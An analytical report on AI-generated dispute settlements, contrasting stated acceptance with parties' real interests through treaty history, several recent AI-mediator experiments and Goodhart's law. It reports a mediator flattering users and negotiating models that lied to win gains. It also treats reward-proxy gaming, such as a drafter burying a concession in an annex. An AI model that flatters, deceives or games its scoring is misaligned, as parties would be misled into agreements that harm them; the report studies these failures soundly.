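# Why AI-generated settlements can be accepted and still fail the parties' interests

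## Positions, interests and what it means for a settlement to fail

A settlement is a set of terms for ending a dispute, whether or not the parties have accepted it. The parties may be a landlord and tenant, a divorcing couple, companies or states at war. Until recently, the terms were written by the parties, their lawyers or a mediator, a third person who helps them agree but cannot impose a result. Artificial intelligence now does some of that work. An AI mediator is a system that helps parties reach agreement by asking questions, summarising, suggesting or drafting. EBSCO's *Integrative negotiation strategy* (2021, since updated), a reference article, mentions AI tools that compare packages of terms and suggest trades, as well as the worry that negotiators will rely on them too heavily.

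Developers of AI mediators usually judge a draft settlement by whether the parties accept it. A settlement can't end a dispute without acceptance, but people also accept terms that leave their needs unmet, and they sign agreements that break down a year later. Negotiation scholars wrote about this problem long before AI mediators existed, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

### Positions and interests

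Much of it comes from *Getting to Yes* (1981), a short book of advice by Roger Fisher, a law professor at Harvard, and William Ury, an anthropologist. *Roger Fisher* (2013), a tribute in the *Harvard Law Review*, credits Fisher with founding a new academic field and says the book sold millions of copies. It also concedes that critics at times dismissed him for writing prescriptions for a mass audience rather than theory. The complaint is partly fair, because Fisher and Ury teach largely by anecdote, which can make a distinction clear without showing how often it matters.

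A position is what a party says it demands or will accept, and an interest is the need, fear or aim behind it. For example, a tenant may demand a lower rent (her position) because she is afraid of having to move before her children finish the school year (her interest). A longer lease might then help her more than a discount.

The book's best-known example is the Sinai, the desert peninsula between the Suez Canal and Israel, which Israel captured from Egypt in the 1967 war. In September 1978, the American president, Jimmy Carter, brought the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, and the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, to Camp David to negotiate. As Fisher and Ury tell it, Egypt demanded the whole peninsula back, while Israel insisted on keeping part of it and refused to return to the situation of 1967. Negotiators drew many maps dividing the Sinai, but none was acceptable to both sides.

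The two countries' interests were easier to reconcile than their positions. Israel wanted security, which in practice meant keeping Egyptian tanks away from its border. Egypt wanted sovereignty over land it had regarded as its own since the time of the pharaohs. So the whole Sinai could go back to Egypt, provided that heavy Egyptian forces stayed out of most of it.

Turning that idea into an agreement took a good deal of drafting. Under the *Treaty of Peace* (1979), Israel had three years to withdraw all its soldiers and civilians from the Sinai, and Egypt resumed "its full sovereignty over the Sinai". An annex divided the area into four zones, from the Suez Canal to the Israeli side of the border.

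| Zone | Location | Forces the treaty allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A | Western Sinai, next to the Suez Canal | One Egyptian mechanised infantry division, with up to 22,000 personnel and 230 tanks |
| B | Central Sinai | Four Egyptian border battalions, with up to 4,000 personnel, light weapons and wheeled vehicles |
| C | Eastern Sinai, along the border and the Gulf of Aqaba | United Nations forces and lightly armed Egyptian civil police |
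| D | Israeli side of the border | Four Israeli infantry battalions, with up to 4,000 personnel and no tanks or artillery |

Inspectors were to check compliance at least twice a month, and within 48 hours if either side asked. Other clauses dealt with fears that the words "sovereignty" and "security" do not fully describe. Israeli ships gained free passage through the Suez Canal and the Strait of Tiran, which Egypt had closed to them in 1967. Egypt had also sent UN peacekeepers away that year, on its own authority. Under the treaty, UN peacekeepers could leave only if both parties agreed or the Security Council approved, with all five permanent members voting in favour.

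The textbook version is a little too neat. A state that may not station its army along its own border has less than full sovereignty in the everyday sense, and Egypt accepted limits on far more of its land than Israel did. The example is still a useful illustration, because no line on a map could satisfy both positions, yet a different sort of agreement gave each government most of what it had wanted the land for.

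### What a settlement has to beat

Fisher and Ury also advised negotiators to compare a deal with the best they could do without one, which they called the "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", or BATNA. A party's no-deal value is how well it would do with that alternative. For Egypt in 1978, no deal meant a foreign army in the Sinai and the prospect of another war. For Israel, it meant keeping the Sinai but remaining enemies with its largest Arab neighbour. A settlement must give each party at least its no-deal value, because a party that gets less would have done better to walk away.

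Above that floor there is often room for joint gain, an improvement for both parties over another available agreement. EBSCO's article describes several ways of finding one. In bridging, the parties replace their original proposals with a new one that meets the concerns behind each, as the zones in the Sinai did. Logrolling means trading across several issues, and the gain comes from differences in the parties' priorities. EBSCO describes it as taking turns at getting the better outcome, which understates its value. If a seller cares mostly about price and a buyer mostly about the delivery date, each can concede on the issue it cares less about, and both may do better than if they had compromised halfway on every issue. A negotiator who does not know the other side's priorities can offer about three different packages at once and ask which one it prefers. The answer reveals something about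 the other side's interests, which it may never have stated.

A mediator mostly hears positions, though. An acceptance criterion is a party's position stated as a test that a draft must pass to count as agreeable to that party. Examples include "all of the Sinai", "at least $40,000", and a rating of seven or more out of ten on a questionnaire. Software can easily apply tests like these.

### Accepted, good for the parties, and lasting

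When people call a settlement successful, they may mean that the parties accept it, that it serves their interests, or that it holds. A settlement holds if, over a stated period, the parties keep to its main terms and do not return to the dispute.

The treaty between Egypt and Israel has a fair claim to all of these. Forty years after the signing, the United States Institute of Peace judged the relationship limited but stable, peaceful and of benefit to both countries. But the Israeli opinion column *הסכם מדיני כתרגיל הונאה?* ("A diplomatic agreement as a deception?") (Huberman, 2026) argues that for a decade Egypt has built up forces in the Sinai in breach of the treaty and that Israel has let it happen. The treaty lets the two governments change its security arrangements by agreement, so extra Egyptian troops are a breach only where Israel has not consented to them. According to *בינתיים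 הכל טוב* ("So far all is well"), an August 2026 report in the Israeli newspaper Maariv, the Egyptian foreign minister said that the Camp David agreements still served his country's national interest but that Israel honoured its commitments only "to some extent". Al-Monitor's *Sisi says Egypt has no ‘territorial ambitions’ after Israel’s Smotrich threatens Sinai* (2026) reported that two months later the Israeli finance minister warned that Israel would seize the Sinai if Egypt attacked, and President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi replied that the treaty remained the sole "governing framework" for relations. The settlement is under strain, with each government accusing the other of cheating, but after 47 years it still holds and they have not gone back to war.

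Camp David also produced a text that the same leaders accepted and never carried out. USIP's *Jimmy Carter and the Unfinished Business of the Camp David Accords* recounts that Sadat had insisted on two framework documents, one for peace between Egypt and Israel and one for Palestinian self-government in the West Bank and Gaza. He and Begin signed both on 17 September 1978, so judging the summit by signatures would rate the two documents equally. But the Palestinians did not take part in the summit, and they refused to join talks based on its results. The Center for Israel Education's *September 17, 1978* dates the breakdown of the autonomy talks to the early 1980s. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that Israel had by then left all of the Sinai except one small disputed parcel, while the plan for the Palestinians had "yet to get off the ground". Egypt and Israel were still arguing over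 what its terms meant.

A settlement can also last and still serve one side badly. In September 1944 Finland, facing a Soviet army it could not defeat, signed an armistice that confirmed the loss of about a tenth of its territory and required $300 million in reparations. More than 400,000 people lost their homes for good. Finland paid, kept the terms and never fought the Soviet Union again. The Finns were probably right to sign, because the likely alternative was occupation, but the Soviet army was the reason that alternative was so bad. Coercion lowers a party's no-deal value until poor terms look better than none, so a settlement that exceeds this value may still do very little for that party.

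A bargain that suits both sides can collapse because of an outside shock, even when both negotiated in good faith and understood what the other needed. In 1985 the United States and Canada signed the Pacific Salmon Treaty, which shared out fish that hatch in one country's rivers and swim through the other's waters. Ocean conditions then increased the salmon runs in Alaska, while runs farther south shrank. The balance of catches shifted against Canada, and when the catch limits expired in the early 1990s, the two governments could not agree on a full new set until 1999.

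### The question in symbols

A little notation keeps these ideas apart. Let $x$ be a draft settlement, and let $i$ stand for any one of the parties.

- $s_i(x)$ is a score for how well the draft meets the terms that party $i$ has stated.
- $t_i$ is the threshold that this score has to reach. If the score is the share of a party's demands that the draft meets, and the party insists on all of them, the threshold is 1.
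- $u_i(x)$ is a score for how well the draft, once in force, would serve party $i$'s interests.
- $d_i$ is party $i$'s no-deal value, on the same scale as $u_i$.

A draft is *formally acceptable* when every stated score passes its threshold:

$$s_i(x) \ge t_i \quad \text{for every party } i.$$

Formal acceptability is a property of the text. Acceptance is something the parties do, and they may still refuse a draft that passes all their own tests. The least that their interests require is a different condition:

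$$u_i(x) \ge d_i \quad \text{for every party } i.$$

The question is when a draft can meet the first condition but fail the second. In a milder failure, a draft meets both conditions, but another available draft, $y$, would have given every party more, so $u_i(y) > u_i(x)$ for all $i$. The parties have then missed a joint gain. Neither inequality determines whether a settlement will hold. The Pacific Salmon Treaty, for example, could have satisfied both on the day it was signed and still failed to hold later.

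In the Sinai dispute, the error was the opposite. If Egypt's criterion is "all of it" and Israel's is "some of it", no draft can meet both, and a program that checked drafts against those demands would have rejected the treaty that ended the war. That kind of error is visible because the parties are still in dispute and somebody has a reason to ask what they really want. When a draft passes every test but serves the parties badly, the error is harder to notice because they sign the draft and stop negotiating.

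The symbol $u_i$ is a simplification, because it treats a whole country or family as having one set of interests and one number for how well a text serves them. Real parties are seldom so united, and nobody can measure the number directly. The report uses $u_i$ to name the purpose of a settlement, so that readers don't confuse that purpose with what the parties wrote down.

Because $u_i$ is hard to measure, this is a problem of alignment, the branch of AI research concerned with getting systems to do what people intend. The designer of an AI mediator cares about $u_i$, but $s_i$ is easier to measure. The designer can calculate it as soon as a draft exists, and for thousands of drafts in an afternoon. So the designer trains and compares systems on $s_i$, which becomes a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing that matters. A system can then do exactly what its designer rewarded,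 and produce drafts that pass every stated test, while the parties' needs go unmet. Evidence about $u_i$ arrives slowly. Israel's withdrawal from the Sinai alone had a timetable of three years, and few developers keep a model in service that long.

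## How AI systems produce settlements and what their tests measure

Researchers have tested AI mediators on political discussions, a quarrel between flatmates, a refund dispute and several hundred civil cases from China. None of the researchers could wait to see whether the result served anyone's interests ($u_i$), so they relied on what they could measure during the session: votes on a text, points, questionnaire answers and sometimes another AI system's judgement.

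### A text chosen by simulated election

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to help groups find common ground on political questions. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, most of whom worked in groups of about five on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

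Each person first spends five minutes privately writing an opinion, which averages about 65 words. A large language model (a program trained to predict text) uses all the opinions to write 16 candidate statements for the group. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the 16. The system counts these predicted rankings as votes using the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares statements in pairs and stops near-identical ones from splitting the vote. The group then ranks the winners of several such elections and writes criticisms of the top-ranked one. The system writes new statements in response, and the group ranks again.

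Acceptance enters through the second model, which engineers call a reward model. The researchers trained it largely on rankings by earlier participants, after breaking each ranking into pairs. Let $r_i(x)$ be the score that the model gives draft $x$ for person $i$. The chance that this person prefers $x$ to another draft, $y$, is then

$$P_i(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i(x) - r_i(y))}}.$$

Equal scores give an even chance, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. So $r_i$ corresponds to $s_i$, because it estimates from a paragraph of opinion how well a draft meets what a person has said. Nothing in the system estimates $u_i$. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay from the same group, reports that the simulated election did more than any other component to win people's endorsement.

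Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by training one member of each of 75 groups and promising them a bonus for every statement that the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. They also endorsed it more strongly, a difference that remained after the researchers controlled for its greater length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

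People also preferred statements revised after criticism to the originals, between 64% and 68% of the time across three sets of groups. Their opinions moved closer together, and in one set the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not converge. Some of the acceptance therefore came from people being persuaded to change their minds, which raises separate problems.

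These are good results, but they concern a paragraph that binds nobody. In an online citizens' assembly of 200 people, agreement that Britain should try to have fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, but participants did not have to decide which prisoners to release. Tessler and colleagues also note that people may endorse a statement they don't fully agree with because they think the process was fair, so a high score could reflect either agreement or perceived fairness. This ambiguity would matter more in the other uses they propose, such as contracts and diplomatic negotiations, where the parties would have to abide by the terms.

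Some critics object to making consensus the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites the scholar Volpe, who points out that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. The later essay warns that seeking endorsement from very large groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance".

The evidence on blandness is mixed. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. Each agent interviews its user, writes opinions on the user's behalf, and proposes and ranks group statements. When the researchers compared ten ways of producing a group statement, none was best at both representing the opinions and giving a policymaker something to act on. The comparison covered only ten deliberations, with two language models as judges. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive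 Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) counts a statement as ambiguous if readers disagree about what it would permit in particular cases, and uses language models to simulate the readers. In two large public discussions, the more ambiguous statements did not win broader support. They seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents. So vagueness may be a less reliable way to win votes than the critics fear, although people in those discussions were voting on opinions and had no agreement to sign.

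Low and colleagues found that agents that wrote their users' opinions from memory sounded more alike than agents that first interviewed their users about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. If agents like these vote on a settlement, they may accept it based on views that none of the parties holds in quite that form.

### Interviews before the parties meet

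Human mediators often talk to each side separately before a joint meeting to learn what people want and how much each issue matters to them. Many skip this for lack of time or money. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34% skipped substantive conversations of this kind in civil cases and 61% skipped them in family cases. Bergen and Kraus designed an AI system to hold these conversations.

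The system has four modules, all running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The first infers the user's priorities, mood and attitude to the negotiation. The second uses those guesses to hold a conversation with the user, which moves from preferences and possible trades to how the other side might see things. It is instructed to ask questions and not to suggest outcomes. The third, a critic, checks each message before the user sees it and can send it back. The fourth writes a report for a human mediator. The report lists the interests that the conversation brought out, whereas the Habermas Machine never asks about interests directly.

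In the first experiment, 38 students imagined that they were about to negotiate with two flatmates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty spent eight to ten minutes preparing with the AI system, and 18 spent the same time with a professional mediator. Afterwards both groups trusted their mediator more and were more confident that the negotiation would turn out well for everybody. On a five-point scale, that confidence rose from 3.27 to 4.07 with the AI and from 3.18 to 3.91 with the human mediators. The AI inferred the students' preferences more accurately. Its root-mean-square error, a measure of how far guesses typically miss, was 0.61, against 0.95 for the human mediators.

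The confidence is hard to interpret because the system had no information about what the other flatmates wanted, and they were fictional, so no negotiation followed. Bergen and Kraus acknowledge that a system which talks to one party cannot by itself find trades that depend on another party's priorities. They plan to run it for all the parties to a dispute at once and study how the reports help a human mediator in the joint session, which is necessary to see its effect on a settlement.

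In the experiment, 36.6% of the AI's messages affirmed something about the student or what the student had said, compared with 18.9% of the human mediators' messages. Students who had talked to the AI then rated the disputed issues as more important than before, by an average of 0.20 points, while those who had talked to a human rated them as less important, by an average of 0.36 points. The link between affirmation and these ratings is uncertain because the experiment had so few students, but a mediator who keeps telling people that their demands are reasonable may well make those people harder to satisfy.

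Bergen and Kraus then told the system to affirm less, challenge vague answers and ask what the user would do if the negotiation went badly. They also made the critic stricter. In a second experiment, with 22 students, affirmation fell to 16.8%. Trust still rose, but by less than in the first experiment, and the rise could have been due to chance. A developer choosing between the two versions by how much users trusted them might have kept the flattering one.

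### Mediating an argument

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested an AI mediator in live disputes. They recruited 164 people online to play a seller who had quarrelled with a customer over a basketball jersey. The buyer had ordered it for a sick nephew and believed the seller had sent the wrong one, while the seller thought the buyer had misread the listing. Each had posted a bad review of the other. The two had to settle whether the buyer would get a refund, whether each review would stay up and whether anyone would apologise. GPT-4o always played the buyer, because the researchers wanted disputes heated enough to need a mediator and many human buyers never get angry.

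Some sellers had an AI mediator, some had a human one and some had none. The human mediators were also recruited online and had no professional training. In the AI version, a small model read each new message and rated the need to intervene from one to ten. If the rating was above seven, a larger model, GPT-5, wrote a message.

Before the argument began, each seller divided 100 points among the issues according to how much they mattered. Let $w_{i,k}$ be the points that party $i$ gave to issue $k$, and let $\ell_{i,k}(x)$ be how well settlement $x$ turned out for that party on that issue, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The party's score is

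$$p_i(x) = \sum_k w_{i,k}\,\ell_{i,k}(x).$$

A partial refund counts as 0.5 for both sides. If either side walked away, both scored zero.

The two sides failed to agree in 47.3% of disputes with the AI mediator (26 of 55), 54.2% with no mediator (32 of 59) and 58.0% with a human mediator (29 of 50). If mediators made no difference, gaps at least this large would appear more than half the time ($p = .53$). The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that the AI mediator helped people reach agreement or that the human mediators hindered it.

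The messages differed much more. The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38% of the moments when it could have spoken, compared with 7% for the human mediators. A human might tell the two sides that both would have to give something up, while the AI set out packages, such as a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey and paid the postage, or a partial refund if the buyer kept it. Another language model also labelled sellers' next messages as containing less negative emotion, but its labels agreed only moderately with those of human readers for anger and hardly at all for fear or sadness.

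It is less clear whether the trade-off suggestions led to better deals. The AI mediator's advantage over the human mediators in combined points grew as the two sides' priorities diverged, leaving more room for trade-offs, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p = .056$). Both kinds of mediator could also see the weights each side had entered. In an ordinary dispute, the parties may hide their priorities or never have worked them out, and much of the mediator's job is discovering them.

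Sellers on average gave 38.9 points to avoiding a refund, 30.3 to getting the buyer's review taken down, 15.7 to keeping their own review up and 15.1 to receiving an apology. The AI buyer always gave 57 points to getting a refund, 16 to getting the seller's review taken down, 14 to keeping its own review up and 13 to receiving an apology. The table uses these points to score a few possible outcomes in which nobody apologises.

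| Outcome | Average seller | Buyer | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refund, both reviews stay up | 54.6 | 14.0 | 68.6 |
| Partial refund, both reviews come down | 49.8 | 44.5 | 94.3 |
| Full refund, both reviews come down | 30.3 | 73.0 | 103.3 |
| Partial refund, only the buyer's review comes down | 65.5 | 28.5 | 94.0 |

The first row shows the outcome if the seller walks away and nothing changes. By the average seller's own weights, this is worth 54.6 points, because the seller keeps both the money and the review. Hale and Gratch scored it as zero. That is a sensible rule for paying participants, who lost their bonus if the talks failed, but a poor estimate of what no deal is worth. It makes every settlement look better than no deal, including the full refund, which would leave the average seller 24 points worse off than walking away.

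The full refund also has the highest combined score, because the buyer cares more about the money than the seller does. So a combined score can rise while one party loses. Only the last settlement in the table leaves both parties better off than no settlement, and its combined score is slightly lower than that of an even-handed compromise that the seller would have done better to refuse. Real sellers might have reasons to settle that the weights leave out, such as wanting the quarrel to end. But a mediator that aimed for the highest combined score would steer this seller towards the seller's worst outcome in the table.

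The weights were not stable either. After the dispute, Hale and Gratch asked participants for their preferences again. The rank correlation between the first and second answers averaged .58, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With four issues, swapping the top two priorities and swapping the bottom two gives a correlation of .6. Some participants may have answered carelessly, and some may have discovered what they cared about by arguing over it. Either way, the scores rest on weights that many sellers would have changed after the dispute.

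### Points that the researchers assign

Researchers can avoid shifting preferences by telling people what to want. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, used role-plays from business-school negotiation courses, in which each side receives private instructions and a scoring scheme for the possible terms. The AI systems in their study negotiated for one side instead of mediating, but the same scoring would work for a mediator's drafts. The researchers know $u_i$ and $d_i$ exactly, because the role-play defines them. They can calculate how much a settlement adds to what the parties would have had anyway:

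$$\sum_i \bigl(u_i(x) - d_i\bigr).$$

By this standard, the best systems negotiate well. In a job-offer case with several issues, two copies of GPT-5 averaged 0.960 on a normalised version of this scale, compared with 0.874 for 23 pairs of students near the end of an MBA negotiation course. GPT-5 also bargained against students. It took 60.3% of the gains in a case where price was the only issue. In a hiring case with seven issues, the students took slightly more, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

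The scoring also shows when a negotiator accepts a deal that is worse for it than no deal. The researchers had screened their models, partly by checking that they would walk away when no acceptable deal existed. Most of the models that passed never accepted a deal below their no-deal value. Four did so occasionally, ERNIE-4.5 most often, in about one case in twenty. A test that counted only agreements would have recorded these deals as successes. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such models may lean towards closing a deal even when the terms are bad.

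High scores can also hide dishonesty and preferences that points don't capture. In bargaining between models, those that lied more than their opponents tended to win a larger share of the gains. Zhu and colleagues concede that real users have trouble expressing what they want as points, and that their preferences may not add up neatly across issues. For example, someone may refuse to trade safety for any amount of money. Assigned points are a good test of whether a system can bargain well for interests that somebody has already written down, but not of whether it would find out what those interests are.

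### Simulated parties

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, simulated mediation without human parties, starting from 330 real disputes in a database that China's Supreme People's Court publishes. In one case, Sun agreed in 2009 to transfer the right to live in a government-managed home to a buyer, Gong, for 6,700 yuan per square metre. Gong paid and moved in, but the two fell out before the paperwork was complete. In 2023 the local government banned such transfers, and Sun sued to get the home back. Mediators inspected the property, studied the market and proposed a refund based on 20,000 yuan per square metre, which both sides accepted.

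To protect people's privacy, the database leaves out what they said in mediation. The researchers' program, AgentMediation, simulates these conversations, with language models playing the parties and the mediator. The parties state their claims, the mediator proposes a solution, everyone bargains for up to five rounds, and the mediator issues a final proposal. The researchers ran more than 14,000 simulations and judged them by four measures.

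- **Success rate** is the share of cases in which every party accepts the final proposal.
- **Satisfaction** is how content the simulated parties say they are with the outcome.
- **Consensus** is how far the parties came together on the main issues, in the opinion of a language model that reads the whole transcript.
- **Litigation risk** is the same model's estimate of how likely the dispute is to end up in court.

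The last three run from 0 to 100, where 50 means "medium". In some simulations the researchers also gave the parties a style of behaviour, such as competing (putting their own interests first) or accommodating (putting the other side's first). The table gives the results for cases in which all the parties had the same style.

| Style of the parties | Success rate | Satisfaction | Consensus | Litigation risk |
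|---|---|---|---|---|
| None assigned (default) | 82% | 54.77 | 70.96 | 24.00 |
| Collaborating | 99% | 61.10 | 76.25 | 19.00 |
| Compromising | 99% | 58.67 | 75.25 | 19.25 |
| Accommodating | 97% | 53.35 | 75.50 | 16.75 |
| Avoiding | 37% | 44.73 | 60.75 | 25.50 |
| Competing | 11% | 35.00 | 33.00 | 64.00 |

Accommodating parties accepted the proposal in 97% of cases, but their satisfaction score was only 53.35. Chen and colleagues call this "surface-level consensus". They suggest that the parties suppress their own needs for the sake of harmony and remain dissatisfied, which may undermine a lasting solution.

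The figures only partly support the idea that acceptance can hide unmet needs. Satisfaction was almost as low (54.77) in the default setting, where the researchers had told nobody to accommodate. With the instruction to accommodate, estimated litigation risk fell to 16.75, the lowest in the table, although suppressed needs that were likely to reopen the dispute should have raised it. The figures do show, more modestly, that acceptance was 15 percentage points higher than in the default setting while satisfaction was no higher, so someone who looked only at the success rate would have reported a large improvement.

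Further runs gave mixed results. In a sample of 100 cases, accommodating parties were clearly less satisfied than default ones (47.20 against 56.82), though their litigation risk was again lower. When the researchers switched to another language model, GLM-4-Plus, accommodating parties were slightly more satisfied than default ones (68.01 against 66.87). Chen and colleagues say the pattern recurred with the second model, but it did so only in comparison with compromising and collaborating parties, and the gap was small.

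The measures also differ in reliability. Three legal experts scored 50 cases for each of the last three measures, and the researchers used Cohen's kappa to compare their scores with the AI judge's. Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Measure | AI judge and experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | .358 | .344 |
| Consensus | .519 | .529 |
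| Litigation risk | .672 | .613 |

Agreement was lowest on satisfaction, the measure on which the idea of surface-level consensus depends. The experts did not agree with one another very well, and the AI judge agreed with them to about the same degree, so a gap of one or two points in satisfaction means little.

Agreement on litigation risk was much better, but nobody could check whether these forecasts were right, because the simulated parties could never go on to sue. Experts and language models might share the same mistaken idea of which settlements fail. Legal experts also compared 20 simulations with human versions of the same disputes and called most aspects a tie. This is reassuring about how the conversations read, but legal experts had reconstructed the human versions because the real ones were secret.

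### Real talks, and what happens afterwards

AI is also used in higher-stakes negotiations. Kirill Dmitriev, the Russian president's envoy, said in November 2026 that he uses it on drafts of an agreement on Ukraine. Dmitriev negotiates for one side, so the AI is advising a party rather than mediating. It may help him see what Ukraine could accept, but an adviser focused on getting a signature has no particular reason to consider whether the terms would serve Ukrainians or Russians.

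The experiments help little with that question because they ended too soon. Tessler and colleagues surveyed people immediately before and after their discussions. Bergen and Kraus stopped before the negotiation. The sellers in the jersey dispute had no refund to pay, and learned at the end that the buyer had been a machine. None of these studies reports following up with participants months later, which would be impossible with simulated parties.

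Support for an AI-generated settlement may weaken over time. In the Habermas Machine's procedure, people submit their views privately and never talk to one another, which protects them from social pressure but gives them no chance to build trust. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* leaves open whether proposals reached this way will keep people's support and be carried out, and suggests that a policy everyone backs in principle may still fail in practice if they do not trust each other.

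## Why the draft that scores highest on acceptance may not be the best one

A draft can please both sides when they sign it and still leave one of them worse off than having no agreement. Suppose States A and B have a border dispute, and each will accept any draft that scores at least 60 out of 100 on its stated terms. Without a deal, each state would score 50 on a separate scale that measures its interests. An AI mediator writes two drafts.

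| | A's stated terms | B's stated terms | A's interests | B's interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 60 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Draft X | 80 | 75 | 40 | 55 |
| Draft Y | 65 | 62 | 70 | 68 |

Draft X gives A the port and customs revenue it demanded. It also lets B put troops in the hills above A's border villages, as B demanded. A never listed the safety of those villages among its terms, so the troops don't lower A's acceptance score, even though they harm A more than the port helps it. B gains little from the troops, because a garrison there would be expensive and often under fire. Draft Y keeps troops out of the hills and gives each side rather less of what it asked for.

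A system that maximises stated scores picks X, whether it adds the two scores (155 against 127) or compares only the lower ones (75 against 62). Under X, A ends up 10 points worse off than if it had refused, and B gains 5 points instead of the 18 it would have gained under Y. A program that only checked drafts against the thresholds would have passed both and left the parties some chance of getting Y, but this system rejects Y because it ranks a score of 80 above a score of 65.

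A draft that meets more of a party's demands usually serves that party better, so developers have a decent reason to treat a high acceptance score as a sign of quality. But this relationship holds for ordinary drafts, and may not hold for the unusual draft that a system finds when it searches for the highest score.

### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary economics in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives his original wording, but a later version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant sorted the ways this can happen into four types, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes them. The examples in the table apply these types to settlements.

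| Form | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy measures the goal imperfectly, so the top scorer owes part of its score to luck | A draft happens to echo the wording of A's demands |
| Extremal | The proxy follows the goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones | Meeting A's demands helps A, until B has conceded so much that its government falls |
| Causal | The proxy and the goal go together, but raising the proxy does nothing for the goal | Careful drafts tend to be long, so the system writes long drafts |
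| Adversarial | Somebody games the proxy | The drafter puts a concession to B in an annex that A is unlikely to read |

Length is a concern because a reward model may learn to favour long answers when informative answers are often long. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses this example to explain the causal form of Goodhart's law. The models in that study were too weak to game their rewards deliberately, and the paper cautions that its results may not hold for models that can.

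The regressional form is simple enough to calculate. Suppose that, for one party, each draft's stated score is the sum of its interest value and an error:

$$s = u + e.$$

Suppose also that $u$ and $e$ are independent, and that each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. Zero stands for the average draft. Because interests and error vary equally, each accounts on average for half of any score:

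$$E[u \mid s] = \frac{s}{2}.$$

The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. The highest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. So the best of 100 drafts scores about $2.51 \times 1.41 = 3.55$ on average, and its expected interest value is half that, about 1.77.

| Drafts written | Score of the winner | Interest value of the winner | Interest value if the system could select on interests |
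|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 (as in the Habermas Machine) | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Choosing the highest-scoring draft helps the party here, and choosing from more drafts helps more. The highest-scoring of 100 drafts would serve the party worse than an average draft only about 1% of the time. But it would be a mistake to take the score at face value. If walking away without a deal were worth 1 on this scale, the chosen draft would be worse than no deal about 16% of the time, even though its score of 3.55 looks safe.

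*Embedded Agency* suggests that the regressional form of Goodhart's law is the easiest to correct, using Bayes' rule. In this case, that means halving every score. The drafts stay in the same order, so the system would still pick the same one, but the party would have a more accurate number to compare with the value of walking away.

### When a higher score stops helping

This result looks safer than it is because the bell curve makes very large errors extremely rare. Suppose instead that one of the 100 drafts has a loophole that adds 10 points to its stated score and does nothing for the party's interests. That draft will almost certainly score highest, whatever else it contains. Its expected interest value is 0, the same as a randomly picked draft's, so generating 100 drafts serves the party no better on average than generating one.

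Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The stated score is the sum of interest value and error, and the two are independent.
- Interest value has a finite average.
- The error is heavy-tailed, in the sense that when two errors add up to something enormous, it is almost always because one of them is enormous.
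- Very large errors are much more common than very large interest values.

Under these assumptions, the expected interest value of drafts that score above a threshold $t$ falls back to that of an average draft as the threshold rises:

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} E[u \mid s \ge t] = E[u].$$

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error instead has thin enough tails, as a bell curve does, and interest value has no upper limit, interests keep improving without limit as scores rise. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than interest value has, higher scores go with lower interest value among the top-scoring drafts.

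These results are about limits, and a score out of 100 cannot have an infinite tail, so they are best read as warnings about rare, very large errors. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, partly by scoring thousands of pieces of text. The scores mostly looked thin-tailed, which suggests (but doesn't prove) that the errors are too.

Independence is the less plausible assumption. Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it, and they give an example of how much it matters. Let interest value follow a standard normal distribution. Drafts with an interest value between −1 and 1 have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other drafts have no error. The error averages zero at every interest value, and its tails are thin. Yet as the threshold rises, nearly all the winners come from the middling group, because a middling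 draft with a large positive error is far more common than an outstanding draft. The winners' expected interest value therefore approaches 1 instead of continuing to rise. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1 because better drafts within the middling group need a smaller error to win.) Vague drafts might behave like this if they serve the parties only moderately well but readers' scores for them vary widely. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats the problem formally without assuming independence.

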